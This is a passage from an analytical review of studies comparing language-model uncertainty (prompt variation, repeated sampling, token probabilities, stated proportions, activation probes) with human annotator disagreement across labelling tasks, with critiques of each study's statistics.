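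Qwen got an average of 1.70 of the three values right, close to a typical expert's 1.75, but was much worse than the experts at putting them in order. Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 models. The models' first choice was correct for 68% of the texts, but the correct value was among their top three choices for 89%. When the first choice was a neighbour of the correct value on the circle, the correct value was usually second or third. None of the scores in the interview study give credit for choosing a neighbour, so a model that picks Conformity where the experts picked Tradition is marked down as much as one that picks Stimulation.

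Combining models helped less than the reported gains suggest, because those gains are relative to the average single model, which DeepSeek pulls down. Kostina and colleagues tried every group of three models and merged their rankings in three ways. Majority voting and the Borda count, which gives each value points according to its rank, both raised F1 by 9.5 points. The Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences, raised it by 8.2. With majority voting, the average F1 was 55.5, slightly below Qwen's alone, and only the RBO score was higher than Qwen's, at 40.3 against 37.1. A group without DeepSeek might beat Qwen on all three scores, but the published results are averages over the groups.

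The choice of prompt made a modest difference. Averaged over the four models, F1 was highest for the profile prompt on whole transcripts, at 49.0, and lowest for the bottom-up prompt on split transcripts, at 41.3. Copying the experts' procedure did not bring the models closer to the experts' answers.

These averages conflict with the study's claim that the models often vary more across configurations than the experts vary among themselves. Kostina and colleagues base this on the standard deviation of each model's F1 score, which is 25 to 27 points and which they describe as variation between configurations. But the best and worst configurations differ by less than eight points when averaged over the models. If each model varied by 25 points, some models' gains would have to cancel other models' losses almost exactly. A list of three values can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 on a single interview,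 so a standard deviation of about 25 is normal for individual interviews. The published figures probably include differences between interviews, in which case they don't measure sensitivity to the prompt.

### Why the models chose Security so often

Every model chose Security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues show this in a chart but do not give the numbers. They suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or that training may have biased the models towards Security.

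Some evidence suggests a bias in other models. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected morals for 14 stories from people in 14 language groups and from several models. Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash expressed Security and Benevolence more often than the human ones did, and gave less weight to rarer values such as Power and Hedonism. The same two models also labelled the values in the morals, which is a weakness, but the pattern was similar whichever model labelled them. Writing a moral is also a different task from working out what a speaker cares about.

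Chetvergov and colleagues studied a more similar task, and their results suggest a narrower problem. Their models labelled 16.5% of the Conformity texts as Security, but only 1.9% of the Security texts as Conformity. They also often labelled Security texts as Power. But overall, they assigned Security, Conformity and Tradition to 26.9% of texts, when the correct share was 29.9%. If the interview models made the same errors, some of their extra Security picks would be cases where the experts chose Conformity, rather than evidence of a general preference for cautious values.

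The procedure may also have contributed to the excess. The experts started from 58 narrow values, while six of the eight configurations asked the models to rank the ten broad ones directly. Security is a broad category, and people asked about their anxieties will say many things that fit it. If this is the cause, the excess should be smaller under the bottom-up prompt. The experts could also check whether the interviews support the models' choice of Security by rereading the passages the models cite for it.

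### Does overconfidence explain the mismatch?

Llama's and Qwen's answers varied less than the experts' did. Kostina and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic overconfidence and suggest that the overconfidence caused the mismatch in uncertainty structure, but neither inference is secure.

Both models' intervals overlap the experts' interval, but this does not rule out a difference. Llama's median standard deviation is 0.105 below the experts'. If the errors in the two medians are independent, the interval widths imply a standard error of about 0.055 for this gap. That puts the gap at 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For Qwen, the gap is 0.050 and the standard error is about 0.058, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

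The errors are not independent, because the models and the experts worked on the same interviews. A better test would calculate the gap for each interview and resample those gaps. For now, Llama is plausibly overconfident, but the evidence that Qwen is overconfident is weak. Mistral's answers varied slightly more than the experts' did.

Even if both models are overconfident, low spread could reduce rho only by changing the ranking, for example through ties. Llama's answers vary so little that many of its values may be tied at zero spread. These ties would raise rho if the experts were also unanimous on those values, and could lower it if the experts disagreed.

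The pattern across models doesn't support the explanation either. Qwen has the second-smallest spread and the highest rho, while DeepSeek has almost the same spread as the experts and the lowest rho. The rank correlation between spread and rho across the four models is zero, though four models are too few to rule out a relationship.

### DeepSeek's answers are close to random

Kostina and colleagues describe the magnitude of DeepSeek's uncertainty as almost perfectly aligned with expert disagreement, with medians of 0.254 for DeepSeek and 0.252 for the experts. But DeepSeek's answers agree with each other far less than the experts do, with an alpha of 0.128 against 0.389. The medians can still be close because they do not reflect how much the answers vary on the most disputed values.

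DeepSeek's low accuracy suggests that much of the variation in its answers has little to do with the interviews. Its F1 score was 24.9%, while picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 of the experts' three on average, for an F1 of 30%.

DeepSeek's cosine of 0.552 with the experts' profile is also about what random answers would produce. A profile that gives all ten values the same weight would have a cosine of at least 0.55 with the experts' profile, assuming each profile shows how often a value appears in lists of exactly three values. Kostina and colleagues do not say outright that the profiles were built this way, but it seems likely.

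The minimum of 0.55 applies when the experts are unanimous, and these experts were not. Their alpha gives a rough estimate of how much higher the baseline should be, if it treats each value as picked or not picked. With three picks from ten values, the variance of a pick is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An alpha of 0.389 means that disagreement was 61.1% of the chance level. After an adjustment for the small panel, the average variance for a value is

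0.611 × 0.21 × 5/6 = 0.107

The variance for each value is its share minus the square of its share, and the ten shares add up to 3. The squared shares therefore add up to about 3 − 10 × 0.107 = 1.93, and the cosine of the equal profile is

3 / (√10 × √1.93) = 0.68

A model that picked three values at random under each of the eight configurations would score about 0.60. Its profile would be uneven by chance, which lowers the cosine. By this estimate, DeepSeek does no better than random picks. The other three models score well above both random picks and an equal profile, but their lead over the equal profile is only about 0.11 to 0.15, and part of it may come from values that are common in every interview.

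This also casts doubt on the rho scores. Llama gets more than twice as many values right as DeepSeek, but its rho is only slightly higher, at 0.328 compared with 0.309. If a model whose answers are almost random can score about 0.3, much of the other models' rho may have little to do with the individual interviews.

### What the spread across configurations contains

Kostina and colleagues treat each prompt as a different "interpretive lens" on the same task. But adding the profile or using the bottom-up procedure can justify a different answer, and splitting the transcript means the model never receives the whole interview at once. The experts all followed one procedure, so their disagreement does not come from such changes.

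Two of the prompts differ only in an instruction to be objective, which is the closest the test comes to a change of wording. On average across the models, adding the instruction lowered F1 by 4.3 points on whole transcripts and raised it by 0.9 points on split ones. It is still not a neutral paraphrase, because it was meant to stop models from avoiding values that sound bad.

The spread also includes random variation, which only repeated runs could separate out. Kostina and colleagues used each model's recommended temperature. Unsloth recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for DeepSeek, because other settings can cause endless repetition or incoherent text, and the Qwen team recommends 0.7 for its model. The recommendation for Mistral is only 0.15, so chance probably accounts for less of its spread, which was the largest of the four models.

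Some runs of DeepSeek and Mistral produced unusable text, and the researchers replaced them with runs using a different random seed. This excluded their most obvious failures, so the measured spread may understate how unstable these models are.

Kostina and colleagues call their work exploratory and say that more interviews are needed. None of the four models they tested is a current frontier model, and none is a closed model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Newer open models may already do better. On the short texts used by Chetvergov and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B, though smaller than the Qwen model in the interview study, chose the right value 86% of the time, compared with an average of 68% for the 20 models. That test measured only whether models recognise a value, so it does not show whether newer models are also uncertain about the values that divide experts.

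## Larger tests of whether prompt spread rises where people disagree

The interview study's 12 interviews were too few to settle whether a model's answers vary most where people disagree. Two studies with many more texts reached opposite conclusions. Both compared uncertainty across the texts in a dataset, whereas the interview study compared it across values within each interview.

### An early negative result on toxic comments

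Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, ran ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 labelling tasks under 24 prompt variations, at temperature zero. For one task, labelling online comments as toxic or non-toxic, they used only comments that at least 100 people had labelled, so there was little noise in the human labels. They calculated the entropy of the human labels and of the model's answers for each comment, then the Pearson correlation between the two.

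| Kind of prompt change | ChatGPT | Llama 70B | Llama 13B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Small wording changes | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Mention of a tip | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Output format | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Changes that caused refusals or altered the model's whole behaviour | −0.38 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.36 |

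Over all the variations, every model's answers changed more on comments that people agreed about. Salinas and Morstatter conclude that annotator disagreement explains little about why answers change.

The strongest negative correlations come from prompts that caused refusals or changed the model's behaviour as a whole. Two of these prompts made about 90% of ChatGPT's replies unusable. Such prompts can create spread even on clear comments. Suppose a model answers sensibly under 20 prompts and calls everything toxic under four others. A clearly harmless comment then gets a 20–4 split, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. A borderline comment that the model calls toxic under all 24 prompts has an entropy of zero, so the harmless comment appears more uncertain.

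The small wording changes, such as an added space, a greeting, a closing "thank you" or a command in place of a question, are a fairer test. Here the two stronger models have positive correlations, but even 0.15 means that human disagreement accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the model's entropy. The correlations may be low partly because these changes seldom altered an answer. Adding a space changed about 5% of ChatGPT's answers over the 11 tasks, so the entropy was probably zero on most comments, which would make a high correlation hard to reach.

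### Political texts under 64 prompts

Nakamura and colleagues found the opposite for most of their models. Three doctoral students on the team independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written rules. Each task was a yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent.

They built the prompts from six components: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, alternative names for the label, a description of the original study and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step. Switching each component on or off gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts. They ran all 64 on seven open-weight models and calculated the Gini impurity of the answers to each text. The table compares the average impurity for texts on which the three coders agreed and texts on which they disagreed. The more reliable studies are the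 seven in which human alpha was above 0.4.

| Model | More reliable: coders agreed | More reliable: coders split | Less reliable: coders agreed | Less reliable: coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
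| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.190 |

In the more reliable studies, two randomly chosen prompts gave GPT-OSS different labels about 4% of the time when the coders agreed and 17% of the time when they disagreed. For six of the seven models, answers varied significantly more on the disputed texts in both groups of studies. Mistral's answers varied slightly less on those texts, but the difference was not significant in either group.

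The 64 prompts differ in content as well as wording, and some leave out the classification rules. A human coder would want those rules, so a careful person might also answer differently without them. Including the rules raised the models' agreement with the human labels by about three percentage points on average, more than any other component. Part of the spread on disputed texts may therefore be a reasonable response to missing rules.

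Each comparison also pools texts from seven studies. If one study has vague rules, its coders may disagree more often and the models' answers may vary more on all of its texts. The pooled figures would then show a gap even if, within each study, the models' answers did not vary more on the texts where coders disagreed. Dividing the studies into two groups reduces this problem, and comparing texts within each study would remove it.

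### Repeated runs and disagreement between models

Nakamura and colleagues also ran a single prompt ten times at temperature 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. For three of the seven models, the share of such texts was significantly higher among disputed texts, rising from 11% to 41% for GPT-OSS, from 13% to 31% for Llama and from 1% to 6% for Qwen2.5 14B. For the other four models, the difference was about three percentage points or less.

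For Qwen2.5 7B and the two Gemma models, the reason is that repeating a prompt changed the label on only 1% to 3% of texts, disputed or not. Yet the spread across the 64 prompts separated disputed from agreed texts for all three, so changing the instructions revealed uncertainty that repeated runs missed. Since random sampling so rarely changed these models' labels, it can't explain much of their prompt spread. It could explain more of the spread for GPT-OSS and Llama.

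The gap between agreed and disputed texts was larger for disagreement between models than for prompt spread in any single model. When 13 models were given the same prompt, their average Gini impurity rose from 0.075 on agreed texts to 0.250 on disputed texts in the more reliable studies, and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the others. Nakamura and colleagues repeated this test on three further studies, using detailed rules written by other researchers and analysing each study separately. The gaps were still between 0.14 and 0.23, so pooling the studies does not explain the result for disagreement between models. When they used the original annotators' labels instead of their own, the gap was 0.14 in one study and 0.09 in another, the latter just short of statistical significance.

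They also asked five specialists to label texts from two of the 14 studies, using the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they disagreed most. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts. On the low-agreement texts they did so 60% of the time, not far above the 50% that coin flips would produce. The contrast would be weaker over a full dataset, because these texts came from the two extremes.

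Other work partly supports this result. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), agreement between models was no better than chance on arguments classed as ambiguous (alpha = −0.05). *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared simulated and human judgments of 20 university free-speech policies. The policies that divided the simulated judges also tended to divide people, but the second study varied the simulated judgments rather than the wording of a prompt.

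Models can also agree with each other where experts do not. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. On the contested grades, most models matched two of the examiners, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. A researcher relying on disagreement among those three models would have missed much of the dispute. Prompt spread could miss disputes in the same way if a model has learned one reading and applies it under every wording.

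### Clearer rules as evidence of a shared cause

If unclear texts and rules cause both people and models to vary, disputed texts should have something in common. Nakamura and colleagues tested general features such as length, rare words, hedging and negation. Human coders disagreed more on longer texts, but no feature significantly predicted disagreement between models. The difficulty seems to lie in how a text fits the rules of its task. In one task, for example, coders had to decide whether an MP's routine thanks and praise counted as emotive rhetoric.

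They tested this explanation by rewriting the rules for one study, in which coders decided whether advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned political rather than military matters. With the new rules, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Agreement fell for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

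This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the rules and kept the texts the same. But the three coders wrote the new rules themselves after labelling the texts once, so they may have agreed more partly because they had come to think alike. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because crowd workers in a separate test also agreed more under the new rules. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned these workers to the old or new rules for 20 of the texts. The average Gini impurity of their labels was 0.42 under the old rules and 0.29 under the new ones.

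The rise in agreement between models and people is harder to interpret, because a model cannot agree with all three coders when they disagree with each other. Its average agreement with them can rise just because they now agree more with each other. A more direct test would run many prompts under both sets of rules and check whether prompt spread falls on the texts that the new rules clarified. The experiment also covers only one of the 14 tasks.

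### Why the two studies differ

The prompt changes were very different. Removing a classification rule should matter most for texts whose label depends on that rule, which are likely to be the texts coders disagree on. Adding a greeting or changing the output format has no such connection to the text.

Wording changes that seem equally minor can have very different effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one annotation prompt in several ways that kept its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The version with restructured clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. A correlation between prompt spread and human disagreement therefore depends on which small wording changes a researcher includes.

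The models also differed in ability. On the toxicity task, small wording changes gave positive correlations only for the two stronger models. Llama 2 7B answered 42% of questions correctly over the 11 tasks with the standard prompt, although most of the tasks offered only two labels. A model that can hardly do a task may change its answer on any text, disputed or not. Mistral 7B, the exception on the political texts, was the oldest model in that study and agreed least with the human coders. Its size doesn't explain the exception, because Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are about as small and their answers did vary more on the disputed texts.

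The source of human disagreement may matter too. When 100 members of the public judge whether a comment is toxic, some of their disagreement reflects their different backgrounds. The three political coders had similar training and used classification rules of about ten words each, so more of their disagreement probably came from the texts and rules, which the models also received.

Prompt spread can occur without ambiguity. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased mathematics problems and factual questions, most of which have one right answer. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the automatic test of equivalence at least 92% of the time. Models' answers often changed between paraphrases, even though overall accuracy changed little.

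Running both sets of prompts on both datasets with the same models would show how much each of these differences matters.

### What a gap between two averages shows

The results for the political texts show that prompt spread is higher on average when three coders split. They don't show how well it picks out individual disputed texts. Take GPT-OSS in the more reliable studies, where the coders agreed on 565 texts and split on 135. Its averages of 0.041 and 0.165 are consistent with two very different situations:

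- **Perfect separation.** Every agreed text has an impurity of 0.041 and every disputed text has 0.165. A researcher could find all 135 disputed texts without a single false alarm.
- **Weak separation.** The prompts split evenly on a third of the disputed texts and 8% of the agreed ones, and they all give the same label on the rest. Flagging the texts with any spread would find 45 of the 135 disputed texts, along with 46 agreed ones.

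The correlation between prompt spread and whether the coders split would be 1 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. These averages don't allow a correlation below 0.29, because Gini impurity for yes/no answers cannot exceed 0.5. The published p-value suggests a true correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. That is stronger than the 0.12 to 0.15 for toxic comments, but prompt spread would still miss many disputed texts. GPT-OSS also had the largest gap of the seven models in these studies.

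The comparison also cannot show whether prompt spread is higher on texts that divide people evenly than on texts where a small minority dissents, because three coders giving yes/no answers can only agree or split two to one. A panel this small misses some disputes, so some texts in the agreed group are really disputed, which makes the measured gap between the two groups smaller than the true one.

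Much of the gap may come from the easy distinction between clearly irrelevant texts and the rest. In several of the 14 studies, few texts belong to the category, and many are so clearly irrelevant that people rarely disagree about them and models' answers vary little across prompts. These texts raise the correlation just as undisputed values raise rho, so a stricter test would leave them out.

### How much the answers vary

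Like rho, a gap between averages doesn't measure how large the uncertainty is, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. In the more reliable studies, two coders disagreed on 12.9% of texts on average. Two of the 64 prompts produced different answers on 6% to 10% of texts for six of the models, and on 19% for Mistral. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 24.8% for the coders, 7% to 16% for the six models and 21% for Mistral. Six of the seven models were therefore overconfident relative to the coders, even though some of their prompts left out the rules.

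In the less reliable studies, Mistral came closest to matching the amount of human disagreement, but it was the only model whose answers did not vary more on the disputed texts.

Spread depends on the prompts as well as the model, so these percentages would change with different components. Giving people the same rewordings makes the comparison fairer. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, for tasks in which a model grades answers or conversations. They gave five models an original prompt and four paraphrases, and had ten annotators grade material under the same instructions. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as alpha does, averaged 0.40 across prompts for the models and 0.80 for people. It was 0.89 when the models repeated a single prompt at a temperature near zero, so the rewording caused most of the models' inconsistency.

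People were clearly more consistent in that study, but how much more is uncertain. The annotators' alpha was only 0.63, although alpha and Fleiss' kappa are usually close. In *Prompt Lottery*, average kappa also varied by type of task. It was 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.69 for whether the evidence supported it, compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for qualities of a conversation such as whether it was interesting. This fits the idea that models vary more where judgments are subjective. But the first two tasks used a five-point scale and the conversation tasks used yes/no answers, which may affect the comparison. Subasic and colleagues also did not test whether the models varied most on the items people disagreed about.

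*JudgeSense* (2026) supports the finding that rewording a prompt produces more variation than rerunning it. It compared how consistently 25 models answered reworded prompts with how consistently they answered the same prompt repeatedly. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

The tweet study by Reiter and colleagues found a smaller difference between models and people. None of the human task versions asked for a confidence score, so the researchers also compared them with only the six model designs that didn't ask for one. Across those designs, the share of tweets that models labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much as it did across the human versions, and the share labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. These figures are based on totals over 3,000 tweets, so they don't show which tweets'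 labels changed.

The same change can also have opposite effects on people and models. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together, instead of separately, lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points. Asking about them together raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first. So a researcher can't predict how a model will respond to a new task design by testing it on people.

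## Repeated sampling, token probabilities and stated proportions compared with human disagreement

A researcher can reword a prompt to estimate how much people would disagree about an item. The researcher can also run one prompt many times and count the answers, read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, or ask the model what share of people would choose each label.

Repeated sampling and token probabilities are closely related. If the model's reply is a single token, such as "A" or "yes", the share of "yes" replies at temperature 1 approaches the probability of that token as the number of runs grows. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, point out that reading the probabilities from one run gives the same information as a very large number of repeats. But these probabilities aren't available for most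 closed models. The two methods give different results when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may differ between runs.

A stated proportion is a model's prediction of how annotators would label an item, which need not match how the model would label it. A model could label a post hateful in every run and still correctly estimate that only 60% of annotators would agree.

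### Stated proportions against repeated runs

Ni and colleagues compared repeated runs, in which each model answered the same prompt ten times, with stated proportions, in which it estimated the percentage of annotators who would apply a label. They used five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab labelled for hate speech, one contains people's preferences between chatbot replies, and three contain posts labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. From each dataset they drew 1,000 items at random, plus 200 disputed items on which at least two annotators had rejected the majority label. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

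The comparison excludes the largest models because repeated runs cost too much. It covers 120 pairs of results that differ only in the method. Stated proportions had the higher VarCorr (the correlation between the model's variance and the annotators') in 95% of the pairs, and were closer to the share of annotators who chose each label in 92.5%. Repeated runs usually predicted the majority label better, with stated proportions doing so in only 28% of the pairs.

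The differences in VarCorr were often large. When Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning or examples, its stated proportions had a VarCorr between 0.13 and 0.41, depending on the dataset. With repeated runs, the range was 0.01 to 0.07.

The comparison is unfair to repeated runs, though, because the prompt asked how the majority of annotators would label a post, not whether the post was hateful. If 60% of annotators labelled a post hateful and 40% did not, a model that correctly predicted this split should answer "hateful" all ten times, which gives a variance of zero. Its answers should vary only if it is uncertain which label has the majority. The result shows that asking for the majority label is a poor way to measure disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about repeated runs of an ordinary labelling prompt. Those may not do much better, since some models' labels rarely changed across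 ten runs in the political science tasks.

The table shows the average VarCorr of stated proportions on the random samples, without examples in the prompt. The last column is for DeBERTa, a small language model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels.

| Dataset | Chat models, immediate answer | Chat models, step by step | Reasoning models | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
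| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Even at the best prompted average, 0.37, the stated proportions account for only about 14% of the differences in human variance. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the human labels, since many items had only four or five annotators.

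DeBERTa was trained on 2,000 texts per dataset (1,250 for chatbot preferences), each paired with the share of annotators who applied the label. It had a higher VarCorr than any prompted model on four of the five datasets. On chatbot preferences it failed almost completely, while the best prompted model reached a VarCorr of 0.23. Such training requires many texts with several labels each, which most annotation projects don't have.

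Ni and colleagues also put five example items, with their human percentages, in the prompt. This raised VarCorr in 80% of comparisons on hate speech but in only 27% on chatbot preferences. Larger models usually did better, although size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement. On negative emotion, larger models were worse at predicting disagreement.

### Reasoning models and disputed items

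Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, like those in mathematics and coding. A model trained this way might learn to expect one right answer, even where people reasonably differ. To test this, Ni and colleagues paired each reasoning model with a chat model built from the same base model.

On the disputed items, the reasoning models' stated proportions were closer to the annotators' shares in only 18% of comparisons with chat models. Telling chat models to reason step by step brought their proportions closer to the annotators' shares in 70% of comparisons. The table gives the average distance from the annotators' shares on these items, calculated from the published figures for the five datasets. A lower number means a closer match.

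| | No examples in prompt | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning models | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step. But when the prompt had no examples, they did slightly better than chat models that answered immediately.

All of these distances are also larger than a model could get without reading the items. On every disputed item, between a third and two thirds of the annotators applied the label, so a model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. Any model that gives percentages near one half scores well on this test, whether or not it can tell which items people dispute.

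Low error on disputed items can be misleading. ModernBERT, another small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, had the lowest error of any model on the disputed chatbot-preference items, 0.09. But its VarCorr on the random sample was 0.003, so its predictions gave almost no indication of which items were disputed.

The reasoning models' main fault may therefore be that their percentages are too extreme, which is an error in the magnitude of uncertainty. Two other results fit this reading. The reasoning models were closer to the annotators' shares in 62% of comparisons on the random samples, where many items are undisputed and extreme percentages are often right. Their VarCorr, which measures structure, did not differ significantly from that of the chat models.

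Ni and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation, based on 40 hate speech posts for which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different percentages. In about 85% of cases, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed all annotators would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people with different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not count "the left" as a protected group, but V3 reasoned that people on the left might find a post about them offensive. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code makes a model focus on the objective parts of a prompt.

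This is plausible, but 40 posts are weak evidence. They were the posts on which the two models differed most, so they may not be typical, and they involve only the largest pair of models. The written reasoning also may not have determined the percentage. V3's greater uncertainty did not always come from considering other people's views, because chat models also gave higher hate scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks. For example, a chat model gave "DEFEND EUROPA" a score of 0.6 and a reasoning model gave it 0.3, though no annotator had called it hateful.

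The effect of the training is also uncertain, because four of the five reasoning models were "distilled" versions, which learned from text that R1 had generated and not directly from checkable problems. The amount of reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since forcing the models to reason for longer made little difference. A better test would measure one model's stated proportions before and after training on checkable problems, with nothing else changed.

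### Token probabilities and public opinion

Token probabilities can give several measures of uncertainty. Suppose a survey question has three options, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.5, "B" 0.3 and "C" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over tokens that are not answers. *Choice entropy* leaves out the other tokens and rescales the three options to 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which gives 1.35 bits. *Total entropy* uses every token in the model's vocabulary. *Top-k entropy* uses only the k most probable tokens, and *top-p entropy* uses only the most probable tokens that have a combined probability of p.

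Moore, Watson and their co-authors tested eight uncertainty measures on 38 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with at least 5,000 respondents. They chose opinion questions so that gaps in factual knowledge would not confuse the comparison. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy of respondents' answers. Top-k entropy, with k set to 10, tracked human uncertainty most closely overall, but it did worse in larger models. A combination of several measures predicted human entropy with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it.

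These results are imprecise because they come from only 38 questions. Moore and colleagues treated any correlation of at least 0.3 as significant, but the usual threshold for 38 data points is about 0.32.

*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) reported a later, larger test, using 2,998 questions from US opinion polls and ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nine measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human entropy in every model: choice entropy, total entropy, top-k entropy for all five values of k, and top-p entropy for p of 0.9 and 0.95. The probability of the single most likely token did not correlate consistently. Unlike in the earlier test, the best measures did not do worse in larger models.

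These are among the highest correlations between model and human uncertainty in this field, which is surprising because the models were poor at predicting what people chose. The models' top answer matched the public's most common answer on 27% to 43% of questions, compared with about 27% for guessing. Their rankings of the options were no closer to the public's than chance.

The number of options may explain much of this correlation. The questions had 3.8 options on average, but some had two and others had many more. An even split over two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even split over eight has 3 bits. Entropy therefore tends to be higher on questions with more options, for both people and models, even if the model has no information about public opinion. Moore and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Computing the correlation separately for questions with the same number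 of options would show how much of it remains.

### Facts, open answers and internal activations

A later study did adjust for the number of options, and it found weaker correlations. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They divided human entropy by its maximum, so a question with many options no longer scored higher automatically. The results varied by dataset:

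- On 421 general knowledge questions that older adults had answered, most models showed a weak to moderate correlation.
- On 504 reading comprehension questions, only some models and measures showed one.
- On 8,724 questions modelled on the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach, the correlation was consistent but very weak.

The game show questions are the closest of the three to an opinion poll, and their number of options varies. The correlation on these questions is very weak, which is consistent with the number of options having inflated the earlier result, but the questions also differ in other ways.

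The strongest of the three results, on general knowledge questions, is the least relevant to subjective labelling. These questions have right answers, so people's answers vary mostly because some people don't know the right one. A model and a group of people can both be uncertain about an obscure fact without the model's uncertainty reflecting any difference of opinion.

When the models had to answer the general knowledge questions in their own words, the correlation with human uncertainty almost vanished. This test measured human uncertainty by people's average response time, because there were no fixed options from which to compute an entropy. Response times had correlated less well than entropy in the multiple-choice version, so the change of measure may account for part of the drop.

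The 30 models formed 15 pairs, each made up of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. On the general knowledge questions, the instruction-trained versions matched human uncertainty less well on nearly every measure. Moore and colleagues found that the same training made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. These findings matter for annotation because researchers nearly always use instruction-trained models to label texts.

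A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can contain information missing from its output. Moore and colleagues fitted a simple linear model, called a *probe*, to predict human entropy from the activations at each layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer gave a correlation of about 0.6 on questions not used in the fitting, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based measure. They describe this as an extreme example, but the probe also did better than the best output-based measure for the other models.

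The gap is partly due to an unequal comparison. The probe was trained on human answers to similar questions, while the output measures used no human data. Choosing the best of many layers also raises the probe's result a little. In addition, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question is about an obscure topic, even when the model isn't uncertain. In that respect it resembles DeBERTa in the study by Ni and colleagues, which also predicted disagreement after training on human labels. A fairer comparison would fit a similar linear model to the output probabilities.

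### Models that grade other models

Researchers often use a language model as a judge, for example to grade a chatbot's reply from 1 to 9. The judge's probabilities for the nine grades form a distribution, and most systems keep only the most probable grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the rest of the distribution is useful, using four judges, including GPT-4o, and pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one. The distribution's average grade was more accurate than its most probable grade in 92 of 120 cases, so the less probable grades contain information about quality.

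Asking the judge to explain itself first narrowed the distribution. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039. When GPT-4o chose the better of two replies, its standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost no uncertainty to measure.

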